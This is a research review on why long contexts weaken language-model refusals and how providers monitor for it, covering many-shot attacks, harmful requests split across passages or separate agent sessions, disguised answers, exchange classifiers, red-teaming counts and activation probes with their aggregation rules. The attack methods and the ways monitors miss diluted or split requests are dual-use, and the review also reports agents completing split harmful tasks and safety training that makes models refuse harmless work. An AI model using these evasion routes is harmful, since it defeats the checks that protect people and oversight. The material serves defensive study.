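Many-shot attacks may work without examples of compliance. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Llama and Qwen models with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. They found that the total length of the context affected an attack's success more than the number or harmfulness of the examples, but that success did not rise steadily with length.

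*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test without such attacks. Its 1,543 cases each pair a short harmful request with real web documents on a related subject, such as fraud, self-harm or hate speech. The documents average 5,424 words. The researchers gave 16 models each request alone, then with the documents before it, then with the documents after it. They counted a case with documents as safe only if the model answered safely in both orders.

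Every model did worse with the documents. Part of the decline comes from the scoring, because a model has two chances to fail in the long test and only one in the short test. If the documents had no effect and the two answers were independent, a model that was safe on 74% of short requests would score 0.74 × 0.74, or about 55%, on the long test. A model that answers a request safely once will tend to do so again, so scoring alone should lower results by less than this. The table compares the measured scores with this cautious baseline, in percent.

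| Model | Safe on request alone | Baseline if documents had no effect | Safe with documents, both positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90 | 81 | 78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94 | 88 | 77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77 | 59 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 74 | 54 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56 | 31 | 26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 55 | 13 |

The scoring could explain most of the decline for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it clearly doesn't for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama had one of the better scores on short requests among the models with public weights, so a developer that tested only short requests would have had no warning of the decline.

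The subject of the text matters as well as its length. Lu and colleagues compared related documents with unrelated ones and with random words of the same length, and all four models in this comparison were least safe with the related documents. As the text got longer, GPT-4o's safety fell sharply within the first 500 words and then hardly changed, while the Llama models kept getting less safe up to more than 8,000 words. The damage therefore seems to come mainly from relevant text in the prompt for GPT-4o, and from both relevance and length for the Llama models.

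In some cases the models gave harmful details that appeared nowhere in the documents. The researchers suggest that text on a dangerous subject can activate related knowledge that the model would otherwise withhold. In other cases a model refused a request placed after the documents but complied when it came before them, perhaps because the request was then too far from where the answer began.

### Agents with long contexts

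Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested agents with up to 200,000 tokens of padding in most experiments. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents simulated tools and both harmless tasks and harmful ones, such as making and posting disinformation. They chose the easiest version of each task, with detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to use first, so that failures would result from length rather than difficulty. The padding consisted of random tokens, fiction, articles on a related subject or descriptions of other tasks.

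Grok 4 Fast, which has a window of 2 million tokens, changed most abruptly. Its scores on harmful and harmless tasks both fell steeply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens of random padding, and at 200,000 its score on harmless tasks was zero. Its refusal rate fell from about 80%, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. The abstract gives about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while the results section describes a fall by half.

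GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate instead rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens, but was lower at 800,000. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested. DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate changed little until the context neared the limit of its window, then jumped. A provider therefore can't assume that a safety result for one model or context length will hold for another.

Padding placed after the task did more damage than padding placed before it. This matters when applying the results to real agents, because their histories normally come before the latest instruction. Real histories also contain code and tool outputs, which the experiment didn't include. Some refusals may have come from filters run by the services the researchers used to access the models.

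Refusal counts also don't show when an agent refused. Some agents made at least one tool call before refusing, and longer contexts increased the share of these delayed refusals, especially for Grok 4 Fast. An agent that gathers private information and then refuses to publish it has already done part of the harm.

### Incompetence or unsafe compliance

A model that refuses less in a long context may be failing at every kind of task. If it can't complete the harmful task, the missing refusal has little practical effect. Comparing its performance on harmless tasks helps to test for this general failure, which explains much of the agents' results. Grok 4 Fast refused less at 200,000 tokens, but it couldn't complete harmless tasks at that length either.

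GPT-4.1-nano's results also fit this explanation. Its score on harmless tasks halved, from 80% to 40%, while the share of harmful tasks it did not refuse fell from about 95% to 60%. If the two effects were independent, its score on harmful tasks should have fallen to

(40/80) × (60/95) ≈ 32%

of the original figure, and the researchers did observe a threefold drop. They suspect that something other than safety training caused many of the new refusals. The only sign of more unsafe compliance was in DeepSeek-V3.1, whose harmful-task score rose somewhat as padding grew to 50,000 tokens, while its refusals dipped slightly.

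Many-shot jailbreaking worked better on larger models, which learned faster from examples, so incompetence doesn't explain it. Lu and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe only if a judge built from language models found it harmful. A confused answer would usually pass as safe, so incompetence doesn't easily explain their results either. The judge agreed with human labels in 92% of test cases.

Another benchmark, also called *LongSafety* but from a separate project (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), separates the two kinds of failure. It uses multiple-choice questions about texts averaging 41,900 tokens, which were cut to 32,000 for the main test. Of the four options, one is safe and another recognises the danger but gives an unsafe response anyway. The other two typically misunderstand the task or miss the relevant information. On average, six small models chose the safe option 45% of the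 time. They failed to recognise the danger in 33% of cases, and in 22% they chose the option that recognised it and complied. Both failures were common, although choosing a prepared option is not the same as writing a harmful answer.

Measurements inside the model could also help distinguish weakened refusal from general incompetence. The *refusal direction* is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Projecting the activations for a new input onto this direction gives a score for how strongly the model tends towards refusal. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) uses such scores to look for the parts of an agent's context that make it accept requests it would refuse as a chatbot. If the score fell in a long context while the model still performed well on harmless tasks, refusal itself would be weakening. Incompetence would be the better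 explanation if the score stayed high but the model failed at harmless tasks.

For a provider, incompetence is poor protection. It disappears as models get better at long tasks, unless refusal improves at the same time.

### Mitigations and their costs

Developers can train refusal on long inputs as well as short ones. Huang and colleagues built a set of 17,000 long inputs with safe answers, averaging 40,900 tokens. They fine-tuned the six small models on this set, with a limit of 32,000 tokens per input. The share of safe choices on their benchmark rose by an average of 7.7 percentage points, to 53%. About half of the gain came from the models recognising danger more often, and the rest from choosing the unsafe option less often after recognising it. Scores on general ability mostly held steady or improved.

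The long texts themselves contributed less than these results suggest. The researchers also trained two of the models on the same questions and answers without the long texts. Both versions of the training also included ordinary long-context data.

| Model | Before training | Safety data without long texts | Safety data with long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 50% | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51% | 59% | 64% |

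Training without the long texts produced more than 60% of the improvement. The remaining four or five points may still be worthwhile, but they take a lot of computing power. Training the larger of the six models took 16 high-end processors, and attention makes each long example require much more computation than a short one. The benefit also carried over unevenly to longer inputs. At 128,000 tokens, training raised Qwen's safe choices from 50% to 65%, but Llama's only from 49% to 51%.

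Fine-tuning can also change a model's ordinary behaviour. In Ackerman and Panickssery's experiment, the fine-tuned model could still learn from examples and refused fewer harmless requests. But when two other language models compared replies from the fine-tuned and original models in long, harmless conversations, they chose the original's in 52% to 59% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 18% to 23%. The fine-tuned model had lost some of its explanatory style, which a broader set of training conversations might restore.

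Adding safety instructions to the prompt costs much less than training. When Lu and colleagues told models in the prompt to put safety ahead of helpfulness, GPT-4o's score on long cases rose from 40% to 95%, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 13% to 84%. Huang and colleagues got much smaller gains from training, although on a different test. But Lu and colleagues' benchmark contains only harmful requests, so the scores don't show how many legitimate questions about fraud or self-harm the models would also refuse. The benchmark also doesn't include attackers who try to override the instructions.

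A provider can repeat the original request just before an agent decides what to do. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that repeating the request and its image reduced the rate of failed refusals by 7.6% on average. This improvement suggests that the material from tools had drawn the model's attention away from the harmful request, much as harmless text does in a filter, but its small size suggests that this is only part of the problem.

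Examples of refusal in the context can make a model refuse too much, for the same reason that examples of compliance make it comply. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused 14.8% of legitimate tasks after 20 earlier refusals, up from 0%, while Qwen3-30B-A3B still refused less than 1%. A provider would have to measure this effect for each model.

Zhang and colleagues limited the side effects by adding harmless examples only when a separate detector gave an input an intermediate risk score. Inputs with a low score passed unchanged, and the system could refuse those with a high score outright. On Qwen3-VL-8B, this cut the success rate of image attacks from 58% to 26%, while general performance fell from 72.1 to 71.5. Adding examples to every input protected less well and lowered performance to 70.3. The method depends on a detector that can score the whole context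 correctly.

Shortening the context can also weaken refusals, depending on the method. Some systems use an encoder to compress a long text into fewer vectors before the main model reads it. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026), this compression lowered Mistral-7B's refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests from 43% to 32%.

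## Harmful requests spread over many passages

The attacks described so far all include the harmful text somewhere in the input. A user can also build an input that never states the harmful request. For example, a long file of emails might give a family's address in one message, their holiday dates in another and news of a broken lock in a third. Each message is ordinary, but a user who asks for a plan based on those details is asking for a plan for a burglary.

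Two conditions define such a case: no passage states the harmful request, and the passages together imply it. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, write this formally for a harmful goal h that a user splits into parts q₁ to qₖ:

q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, but qᵢ ⊭ h for every i

Here ⊨ means "is enough to accomplish".

The problem is older than long context windows. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, pointed out that the parts of a piece of ransomware can each be harmless, so a user could request them in separate conversations and then assemble them. They concluded that filtering can't guarantee safety without making the model much less useful. In their example the user has to know how the parts fit together, but with a long context window the user can put all the parts into one input and have the model assemble them.

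### Why splitting the text doesn't help

Chunking helps against dilution because the filter can check a harmful passage on its own. When a request is spread over many passages, no single passage contains the whole harmful request.

Even a perfect filter would miss some harmful requests if it judged a document one piece at a time. Suppose fragments A and B are harmful only together. Some harmless documents contain A, and others contain B, so a filter that raises no false alarms must pass both fragments. If A and B then appear in different pieces of one document, the filter passes each piece, and so passes the whole document.

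Each fragment of a harmful request may contain a hint of the harm, and a filter could add up the hints across a document. But the total wouldn't show whether the hints were related. A long toxicology textbook would have a high total even if it contained no harmful request.

Checking combinations of pieces is impractical for a million-token text. Its 1,465 pieces form about 1.07 million pairs. Each piece belongs to 1,464 pairs, so checking every pair would mean reading the whole text 1,464 times. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per pair, a harmless text would set off about 1,070 false alarms. Checking pairs would also miss a request that can be recognized only by reading three or four pieces together, and there are 523 million groups of three and 191 billion groups of four.

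A filter that reads the whole text at once receives every fragment, but each is a tiny share of the input, so dilution is a problem again. The main model also reads everything at once, and it has to find and combine the fragments to answer, so it could refuse once it has identified what the user wants.

### Fifteen models and 100 requests

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tests whether 15 models refuse in this situation, using 100 harmful requests in four forms. In the control, the request appeared word for word in the text. The other forms used two fragments that complement each other, three fragments that each depend on the one before, or four fragments with a missing link that the model must infer. The researchers tested the fragments alone and scattered through old books to make texts of 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. Every text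 ended with the same neutral question.

The table shows the average percentage of safe answers.

| Length of text | Explicit request | Two fragments | Three fragments in a chain | Four fragments with a missing link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments only | 100 | 60 | 54 | 52 |
| 16,000 tokens | 96 | 46 | 43 | 40 |
| 64,000 tokens | 95 | 45 | 41 | 40 |

The scoring was lenient. An answer counted as unsafe only if a judge model gave it the highest of five scores, for fully carrying out the harmful request, so an answer that contained clearly prohibited material but didn't quite do what the user wanted counted as safe.

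Splitting the request reduced safety more than lengthening the text did. With no filler, models were already 44 percentage points less safe on split requests than on explicit ones. The gap grew to 53 points at 16,000 tokens and was still 53 points at 64,000. The number of fragments mattered less than whether the request was split, since going from two fragments to four lowered safety by only 5 to 8 points.

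These averages combine very different results from individual models. In the next table, the figures for split requests are averages over the three forms, again in percent.

| Model | Explicit request, 64,000 tokens | Split request, fragments only | Split request, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 85 | 78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 100 | 44 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 81 | 52 |
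| GPT-oss-120b | 98 | 91 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91 | 24 | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 35 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55 | 27 | 6 |

Apart from Gemini 3 Flash, these models were almost equally safe when the request was explicit, so a test with only explicit requests would have shown little of the difference between them. GPT-oss-120b was the safest of the eight on the fragments alone, but its score fell by 51 points in the long text, while Qwen3-Next became safer. Over all models and lengths, 33% of answers to split requests about cybercrime were safe, compared with 62% for harassment and bullying.

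The main pattern held when Fu and colleagues tested three of the models on all 520 requests in the original collection, and two of them on a different collection. But newer models have replaced most of those in the table, and 64,000 tokens is only about 6% of a million-token window. A separate model also checked the 300 sets of fragments and found that none contained the full request in a single fragment, but 161 had at least one fragment with some hint of harm. The experiment didn't include a filter that checked each fragment, which might have caught some of these.

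### Finding the fragments was not the difficulty

A model that misses a fragment usually can't carry out the harmful request, so poor retrieval would tend to make it look safer. The unsafe answers show that the models found and combined what they needed, but poor retrieval could explain many of the safe answers.

To check whether models could piece the fragments together, Fu and colleagues replaced the harmful requests with harmless ones from similar fields and split them in the same way. GPT-oss-20b, GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash worked out what the fragments implied in 95% to 100% of cases at every length. At 64,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 95% on every form of the harmless task but gave safe answers to 2% to 14% of the harmful requests. Since these three models could do the task, most of their safe answers probably reflect some judgment about harm. Fu and colleagues didn't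 test the other 12 models this way, so Qwen3-Next may have become safer in long texts only because it lost track of the fragments.

The position of the fragments made little difference to how safely GPT-oss-120b answered, but the distance between them mattered. In texts of 16,000 tokens, it answered safely 79% of the time when the fragments were next to each other and 58% when they were spread through the whole text. Confining them to a quarter of the text was no better than spreading them out. Distance made hardly any difference to GPT-oss-20b, which answered safely 70% of the time with adjacent fragments and 67% with spread-out ones.

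### More reasoning, and reminders to check for harm

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers can often set how much. With texts of 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b's share of safe answers rose from 12% at low reasoning effort to 40% at medium and 63% at high. When the model was given only the fragments, the share rose from 72% at low effort to 91% at medium and barely changed at high.

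The written reasoning of GPT-oss-20b suggests why more reasoning effort helps. At low effort and 16,000 tokens, the model put the fragments together without recognising the result as harmful in 73% of cases. In another 20%, it gave a warning but complied. At high effort, these figures fell to 13% and 10%. Its reasoning was also about 12 times as long, which makes every request slower and more expensive, including harmless ones. Better recognition of harm may not explain the whole improvement, because reasoning effort can also affect other aspects of an answer.

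A simpler measure is a standing instruction to consider whether the combined information could cause harm. This raised the average share of safe answers from 20% to 76% for GPT-4.1, from 68% to 97% for GPT-oss-20b and from 78% to 99% for GPT-5.2. It also raised the share of harmless requests on sensitive subjects that were refused, from 2% to 13% for GPT-5.2 and from 5% to 12% for GPT-oss-20b, but lowered it slightly for GPT-4.1. The attacks weren't adapted to the instruction, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

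Safety training had a larger drawback in the one model where Fu and colleagues tested it. Two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model gave safe answers to 55% and 82% of split requests, compared with 34% for the original. But they also refused 36% and 41% of harmless test prompts, compared with under 2% for the original.

### Judging the answer in its context

The model must combine the fragments of a harmful request to answer it, however widely they are scattered. The answer then contains in one place what the input only implied, unless the model disguises the result. The main defense against distributed requests is therefore the exchange classifier, which evaluates the output together with the input.

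*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's version, which replaced a system that had separate filters for the prompt and the answer. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the earlier system had cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But further testing showed that attackers could get a request past the input filter by scattering it through harmless text. They could also have the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that nobody could understand it without the prompt.

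The output filter's weakness is partly inherent. Glukhov and colleagues showed that if a model can transform its answer by any rule the user chooses, a filter with access only to the answer can't distinguish harmless text from disguised harmful text. Giving the filter the prompt as well helps because the prompt often contains the rule.

The exchange classifier first scores the prompt alone, as an input filter would. While the model writes its answer, the classifier scores each small batch of new tokens together with everything before it. If the score passes a threshold, the answer is cut off. The classifier keeps its earlier calculations in memory so it doesn't reprocess the prompt for every batch.

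Cunningham and colleagues found that scattered requests often became detectable once the model began to respond, because the reassembled text tended to resemble ciphers that the classifier had already learned to block. They let their existing input filter read the answer as well, without training it specially for this.

Pramod and colleagues similarly argue that an attacker's messages to an agent do no harm until the agent acts on them. They tested monitors on conversations in which a user splits a harmful task into several ordinary-looking requests. A monitor rating the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful conversations when it saw only that message, and 94% when it also saw the conversation so far. This is good evidence that context helps, but the researchers allowed false positive rates of up to 10%, a hundred times the 0.1% rate at which most flags are already false. Even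 with this context, the monitor's first alarm came at a useful time, between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task, in only 43% of cases. Most of the mistimed alarms came too early, often while the agent was still doing harmless preparatory work.

### How much the red-teaming shows

Cunningham and colleagues tested both of Anthropic's systems by red-teaming, in which people try to break a safeguard to find its weaknesses. Participants could earn tens of thousands of dollars for a method that got detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a method as a serious vulnerability if, for at least six of the questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

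| | Separate input and output filters | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model protected | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Serious vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Serious vulnerabilities per million queries | 18.7 | 8.8 |
| Methods that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Average time to find such a method | 27 hours | 100 hours |
| Relative computing cost | 100 | 150 |
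| Share of real traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |

Anthropic summarises this as cutting successful attempts by more than half. A reduction is plausible, but 15 vulnerabilities are too few to establish its size. If the two systems were equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 about 25% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for its true vulnerability rate runs from about a twentieth of the older system's rate to twice the older system's rate. Even this interval assumes that the queries are independent, but one skilled person may send thousands of them.

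Two later Anthropic systems that also judge whole exchanges add some support. Both first screen traffic with a probe or a classifier that needs less compute. Testers found six serious vulnerabilities in the two systems over 767,000 queries. When all three exchange-based systems are compared with the older one, the probability of a result this favourable arising by chance falls to about 4%. However, these tests used newer classifiers, different rewards and partly different questions. Experts outside the reward programme also found universal methods of getting past one of the two systems, using automated tools and considerable effort.

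Two other differences between the systems could have affected the original comparison. The systems protected different models, and Claude Opus 4 may have been harder or easier to jailbreak than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little because earlier work had found that the classifier largely determines how robust the whole system is. The older system also used a small model to read the answers, while the exchange classifier used a larger one, which is why it cost 50% more. Some of the improvement may have come from the larger model rather than from seeing the prompt.

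The result may also not carry over to other subjects. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon, so the classifier can be strict without refusing many ordinary requests. In cybersecurity, harmful and legitimate requests look alike, and even the whole exchange may not show whether the user is an attacker or a defender. Among split requests, models also did worst on those about cybercrime.

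The comparison also doesn't show how well the exchange classifier works on very long inputs. It doesn't break the results down by length, and the same team cut the texts to 20,000 tokens in a later test on recorded attacks. Length should matter less when the model answers plainly, because the classifier can recognise the harm from the answer itself. But if the answer is disguised, the classifier has to find the few passages in the prompt that explain it, and these would be a very small part of a million-token prompt.

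Disguise makes the model less capable, which is a drawback for the attacker. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but 49% and 32% under two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised answers. The gap between the two attacks suggests that some preserve much more of the model's ability than others, and attackers can look for ones that preserve more.

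### When no exchange contains the whole request

An exchange classifier can connect fragments only if they appear together in its input. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested agents on 253 harmful tasks, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. They split each task into three to nine parts, six on average, and cleared the conversation before each part. Only changes in the agent's working environment, such as saved files, linked one part to the next.

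Three filters that checked each part separately classified about 97% of the parts as harmless. If a filter has an independent 3% chance of flagging each part, it will flag at least one part in about 17% of six-part tasks.

The agents did little better. Six of the seven, including ones built on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, refused between 88% and 96% of the tasks when they received them whole. When the tasks were split into parts, these agents refused at least one part in only 6% to 17% of cases, and the share of tasks they completed in full rose from under 3% to between 43% and 68%. When an agent failed to finish a divided task, it was usually because it made a mistake using its tools.

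Attackers have already used this approach. Kothamasu and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers divided a cyberattack into smaller tasks and had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, carry them out over many interactions.

Providers can keep a record of each user's recent requests and judge them together. This extends the exchange classifier's approach from one conversation to many, but it gives the monitor even more text to process. An attacker can also spread the parts over several accounts, or over models from different companies, so that no provider sees enough of them to recognise the goal. Whoever runs the environment where the agents work may then be better placed to notice. For example, a company whose database is being copied can see all the steps, whichever accounts they come from.

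## Monitoring a million tokens at low cost: probes and cascades

Several of the defences described so far, such as exchange classifiers, give a monitor more text to process. According to Kramár and colleagues, monitoring all traffic with a second language model as capable as the first could double the cost of the service. A smaller filter costs less, but it still has to process every token from scratch.

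Two main methods reduce the compute needed for monitoring. A probe reuses calculations that the main model has already made, so it can score every token of a very long input with almost no extra compute. A cascade runs a classifier that needs little compute on all traffic and passes only the doubtful cases to one that needs much more. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both built systems that combine the two.

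### Reusing the model's activations

As the main model processes a token, each of its layers produces a vector of activations, usually several thousand numbers long. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w·x + b

Here x is the vector of activations for one token, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A high score s means the probe classifies the token as part of something harmful. To train the probe, developers run labeled examples through the main model, which stays unchanged, and adjust w and b until the scores match the labels.

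Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much computation monitoring requires for Gemma 3 27B, Google's open 27-billion-parameter model. A probe that reads all its layers needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate filter with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. The estimate omits the part of the filter's attention computation that grows with the length of the text, so the gap would be even wider at a million tokens.

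Probes also add very little delay. With separate filters, the user waits for the input filter, the model and the output filter in turn, while a probe runs alongside the model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) describes a probe trained on Llama 3.1 8B that ran in under a millisecond, compared with 50 to 500 milliseconds for a typical answer. The probe had 12.6 million parameters, 0.16% as many as the model. Its F1 score was 83.5 on one public safety benchmark, against a published 81.9 for WildGuard, and 82.7 on another, against 84.4. But these benchmarks contain short texts, and WildGuard's good scores on them didn't carry over to long ones.

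Only someone who runs the main model can read its activations, so a company that uses a model through another company's service can't add its own probe. Each new model also needs a new probe, because a probe's weights work only on the activations of the model it was trained on.

### From a million scores to one verdict

Khatri and colleagues scored only the last token of each prompt. That can work for short prompts, but in a long one the signal from a harmful passage can be too diluted at the last token to detect. Monitors for long inputs therefore usually score every token and combine the scores with an aggregation rule.

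The choice of rule largely determines whether a probe suffers from dilution. Suppose that an input contains 50 consecutive harmful tokens that each score +10, and that every other token scores −1. If the input has 500 tokens, the mean score is

(50 × 10 − 450 × 1) / 500 = +0.1

With a threshold of zero, the probe flags the input. If the input has a million tokens, the mean is

(50 × 10 − 999,950 × 1) / 1,000,000 ≈ −0.999

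and the probe misses the same passage. The table compares the mean with four other rules. In it, sⱼ is the score of token j.

| Rule | Combined score | 500 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | +0.1 | −0.999 |
| Attention | Σ exp(aⱼ)·sⱼ / Σ exp(aⱼ) | +6.6 | −0.99 |
| Moving average | highest mⱼ, where mⱼ = α·sⱼ + (1 − α)·mⱼ₋₁ | +10 | +10 |
| Maximum | highest sⱼ | +10 | +10 |
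| Rolling window | highest average of w neighbouring scores | +10 | +10 |

The attention rule learns a second score, aⱼ, for how much each token should count. The table assumes that aⱼ is 3 higher for harmful tokens than for others. This difference helps a lot at 500 tokens but hardly at all at a million.

The last three rules keep the highest value, so harmless text elsewhere can't lower the result. The moving average gives recent tokens the most weight, with α set to 0.5 here. The rolling window averages a fixed number of neighbouring tokens, here 10.

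Kramár and colleagues' attention, maximum and rolling-window probes are somewhat more elaborate. Each first passes the activations through a small neural network, then applies its rule in several parallel copies, called heads, which have different learned weights, and adds up the results. They call the maximum version MultiMax. Their rolling-window probe also applies the attention rule inside each window instead of taking a plain average.

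None of these rules requires going back over earlier tokens. A maximum needs one stored number per head, and a moving average needs its current value and its highest value so far. The attention rule needs two running sums per head, for the numerator and denominator of the fraction. The probe's computation therefore grows only in proportion to the length of the input.

### The price of a maximum

Judging a text by its highest token score causes more false alarms as the text gets longer. Suppose that a harmful token scores +10, while the scores of harmless tokens vary randomly around −1 with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of 500 harmless scores will typically be about +5, but the highest of a million will be about +8.7, which is hard to distinguish from +10. A threshold that works well on short messages would therefore flag nearly every long document.

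Averaging over a window helps because random errors partly cancel out. With 10 tokens per window, the standard deviation of the average falls to 2/√10, or 0.63, and the highest window score in a million harmless tokens is only about +2. A threshold of +5 would then separate harmful inputs from harmless ones at either length.

In practice, averaging removes less of the error, because neighbouring tokens tend to be wrong together. A chapter about poisons can raise the scores of hundreds of neighbouring tokens at once, and averaging over ten of them changes little. Longer inputs contain more such passages, so a probe that relies on its highest-scoring window becomes more likely to raise a false alarm, as does a filter that checks a document in many pieces.

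He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, tried to make probes less sensitive to isolated technical terms. They averaged the scores in every window of 16 tokens, then took the mean of the eight highest window averages instead of the single highest. In training, they also penalised the probe for uneven scores on harmless conversations. They report that recall rose by about 36% at a false positive rate of 1% on tests about biological and chemical weapons.

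The change of rule probably accounts for only part of this. Neighbouring windows overlap, so one token with a very high score raises the average of 16 windows, and the eight highest-scoring windows can all contain it. He and colleagues tested the change of rule separately on the chemical data, and it improved their measure of accuracy by only 1 to 2 points out of 100. Their weapons-related conversations averaged about 3,000 tokens. They acknowledge that performance still gets worse in long, harmless discussions full of technical vocabulary.

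### Google DeepMind's test on 900,000-token prompts

The best evidence on very long inputs comes from Kramár and colleagues' study of probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all single short prompts. They then tested the probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to the model's limit.

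The long prompts were short requests surrounded by public code repositories on related subjects. A harmful request appeared at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The harmless prompts contained ordinary coding requests.

They set each probe's threshold on separate short prompts, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic 10 times as heavily as a missed attack and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question. For comparison, they asked Gemini models to classify the prompts directly. The table shows error rates in percent.

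| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Harmless short prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 99.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 1.1 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0 | 10.0 | 0.3 |
| Moving-average probe | 1.7 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.0 |
| MultiMax probe, 10 heads | 0.4 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.3 |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 0 | 82.1 | 9.5 | 1.1 |
| Rolling-window probe | 3.0 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 0.7 |
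| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a filter | 6.1 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a filter | 55.4 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 0.7 |

The mean and attention probes performed reasonably on short attacks but missed almost all the long ones, as expected from the worked example. The maximum-based probes instead raised too many false alarms. In an extreme case, the MultiMax probe with 20 heads caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The version with 10 heads flagged 7.8%, and results for this kind of probe varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting values.

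The rolling-window probe, which the researchers selected for further experiments, had the best balance among the simpler designs trained only on short prompts. Its error rates are rough estimates because they are based on few errors. The reported miss rates are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, so the probe's 3.0% miss rate would be 7 misses, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 6%. Its 1.2% false alarm rate on harmless long prompts is 10 false alarms out of 812.

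This false positive rate is still too high for the probe to block requests outright. If one long request in 100,000 were harmful, the probe would raise about 1,270 false alarms for each attack it caught. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. When the researchers gave missed attacks one-fifth as much weight, the same design flagged 0.4% of harmless long prompts but missed 10% of the long attacks.

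The researchers also searched for better probes with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. It tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at maximum-based rules without any instruction to do so. The best design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of harmless long prompts. Its overall error was not statistically different from the rolling-window probe's. The search used some long prompts to compare designs, so these results are weaker evidence that a probe can carry over from short prompts to long ones.

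Training on long prompts also solved most of the problem, cutting the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 88% to 1.3%, but it cost 22 times as much. The activations for long prompts didn't fit in the processors' memory, so the researchers had to build a system to move them in and out. A provider pays this cost for each probe it trains, not for each user request. A provider that trains one probe for each new model might well accept the cost, but searching through thousands of designs would be very expensive.

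All the long prompts consisted of a request and a large amount of code. The study therefore doesn't show how often these probes would flag a crime novel or a medical textbook, or whether they would work on a million tokens of video.

### Rewritten attacks and escalating conversations

Long inputs are one kind of distribution shift, a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it receives in use. Kramár and colleagues tested three others: conversations that begin innocently and become harmful over several turns, the short attacks with publicly known jailbreaks applied to them, and harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as natural parts of stories. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each monitor missed.

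| Monitor | Escalating conversations | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 63 | 70 | 48 |
| Moving-average probe | 5 | 3 | 14 |
| Rolling-window probe | 26 | 2 | 42 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 29 | 3 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a filter | 14 | 9 | 21 |

The rolling-window probe did well on known jailbreaks but missed a quarter of the escalating conversations and over two-fifths of the rewritten attacks. This may be partly because the training data contained only 41 multi-turn attacks. Training on long prompts did not help much with either problem.

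The moving-average probe has much better results in this table, but it flagged 75% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity, compared with 11% for the rolling-window probe. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many of the escalating and rewritten attacks as the rolling-window probe, but it flagged 20% of the harmless conversations.

If rewriting a request removed its harmful meaning, missing it would do no harm. The researchers therefore counted an attack as successful only if a model judged its answer to be at least as harmful as one from a version of Gemini without safety training. They conclude that their methods do little to stop adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the monitor and keeps adjusting.

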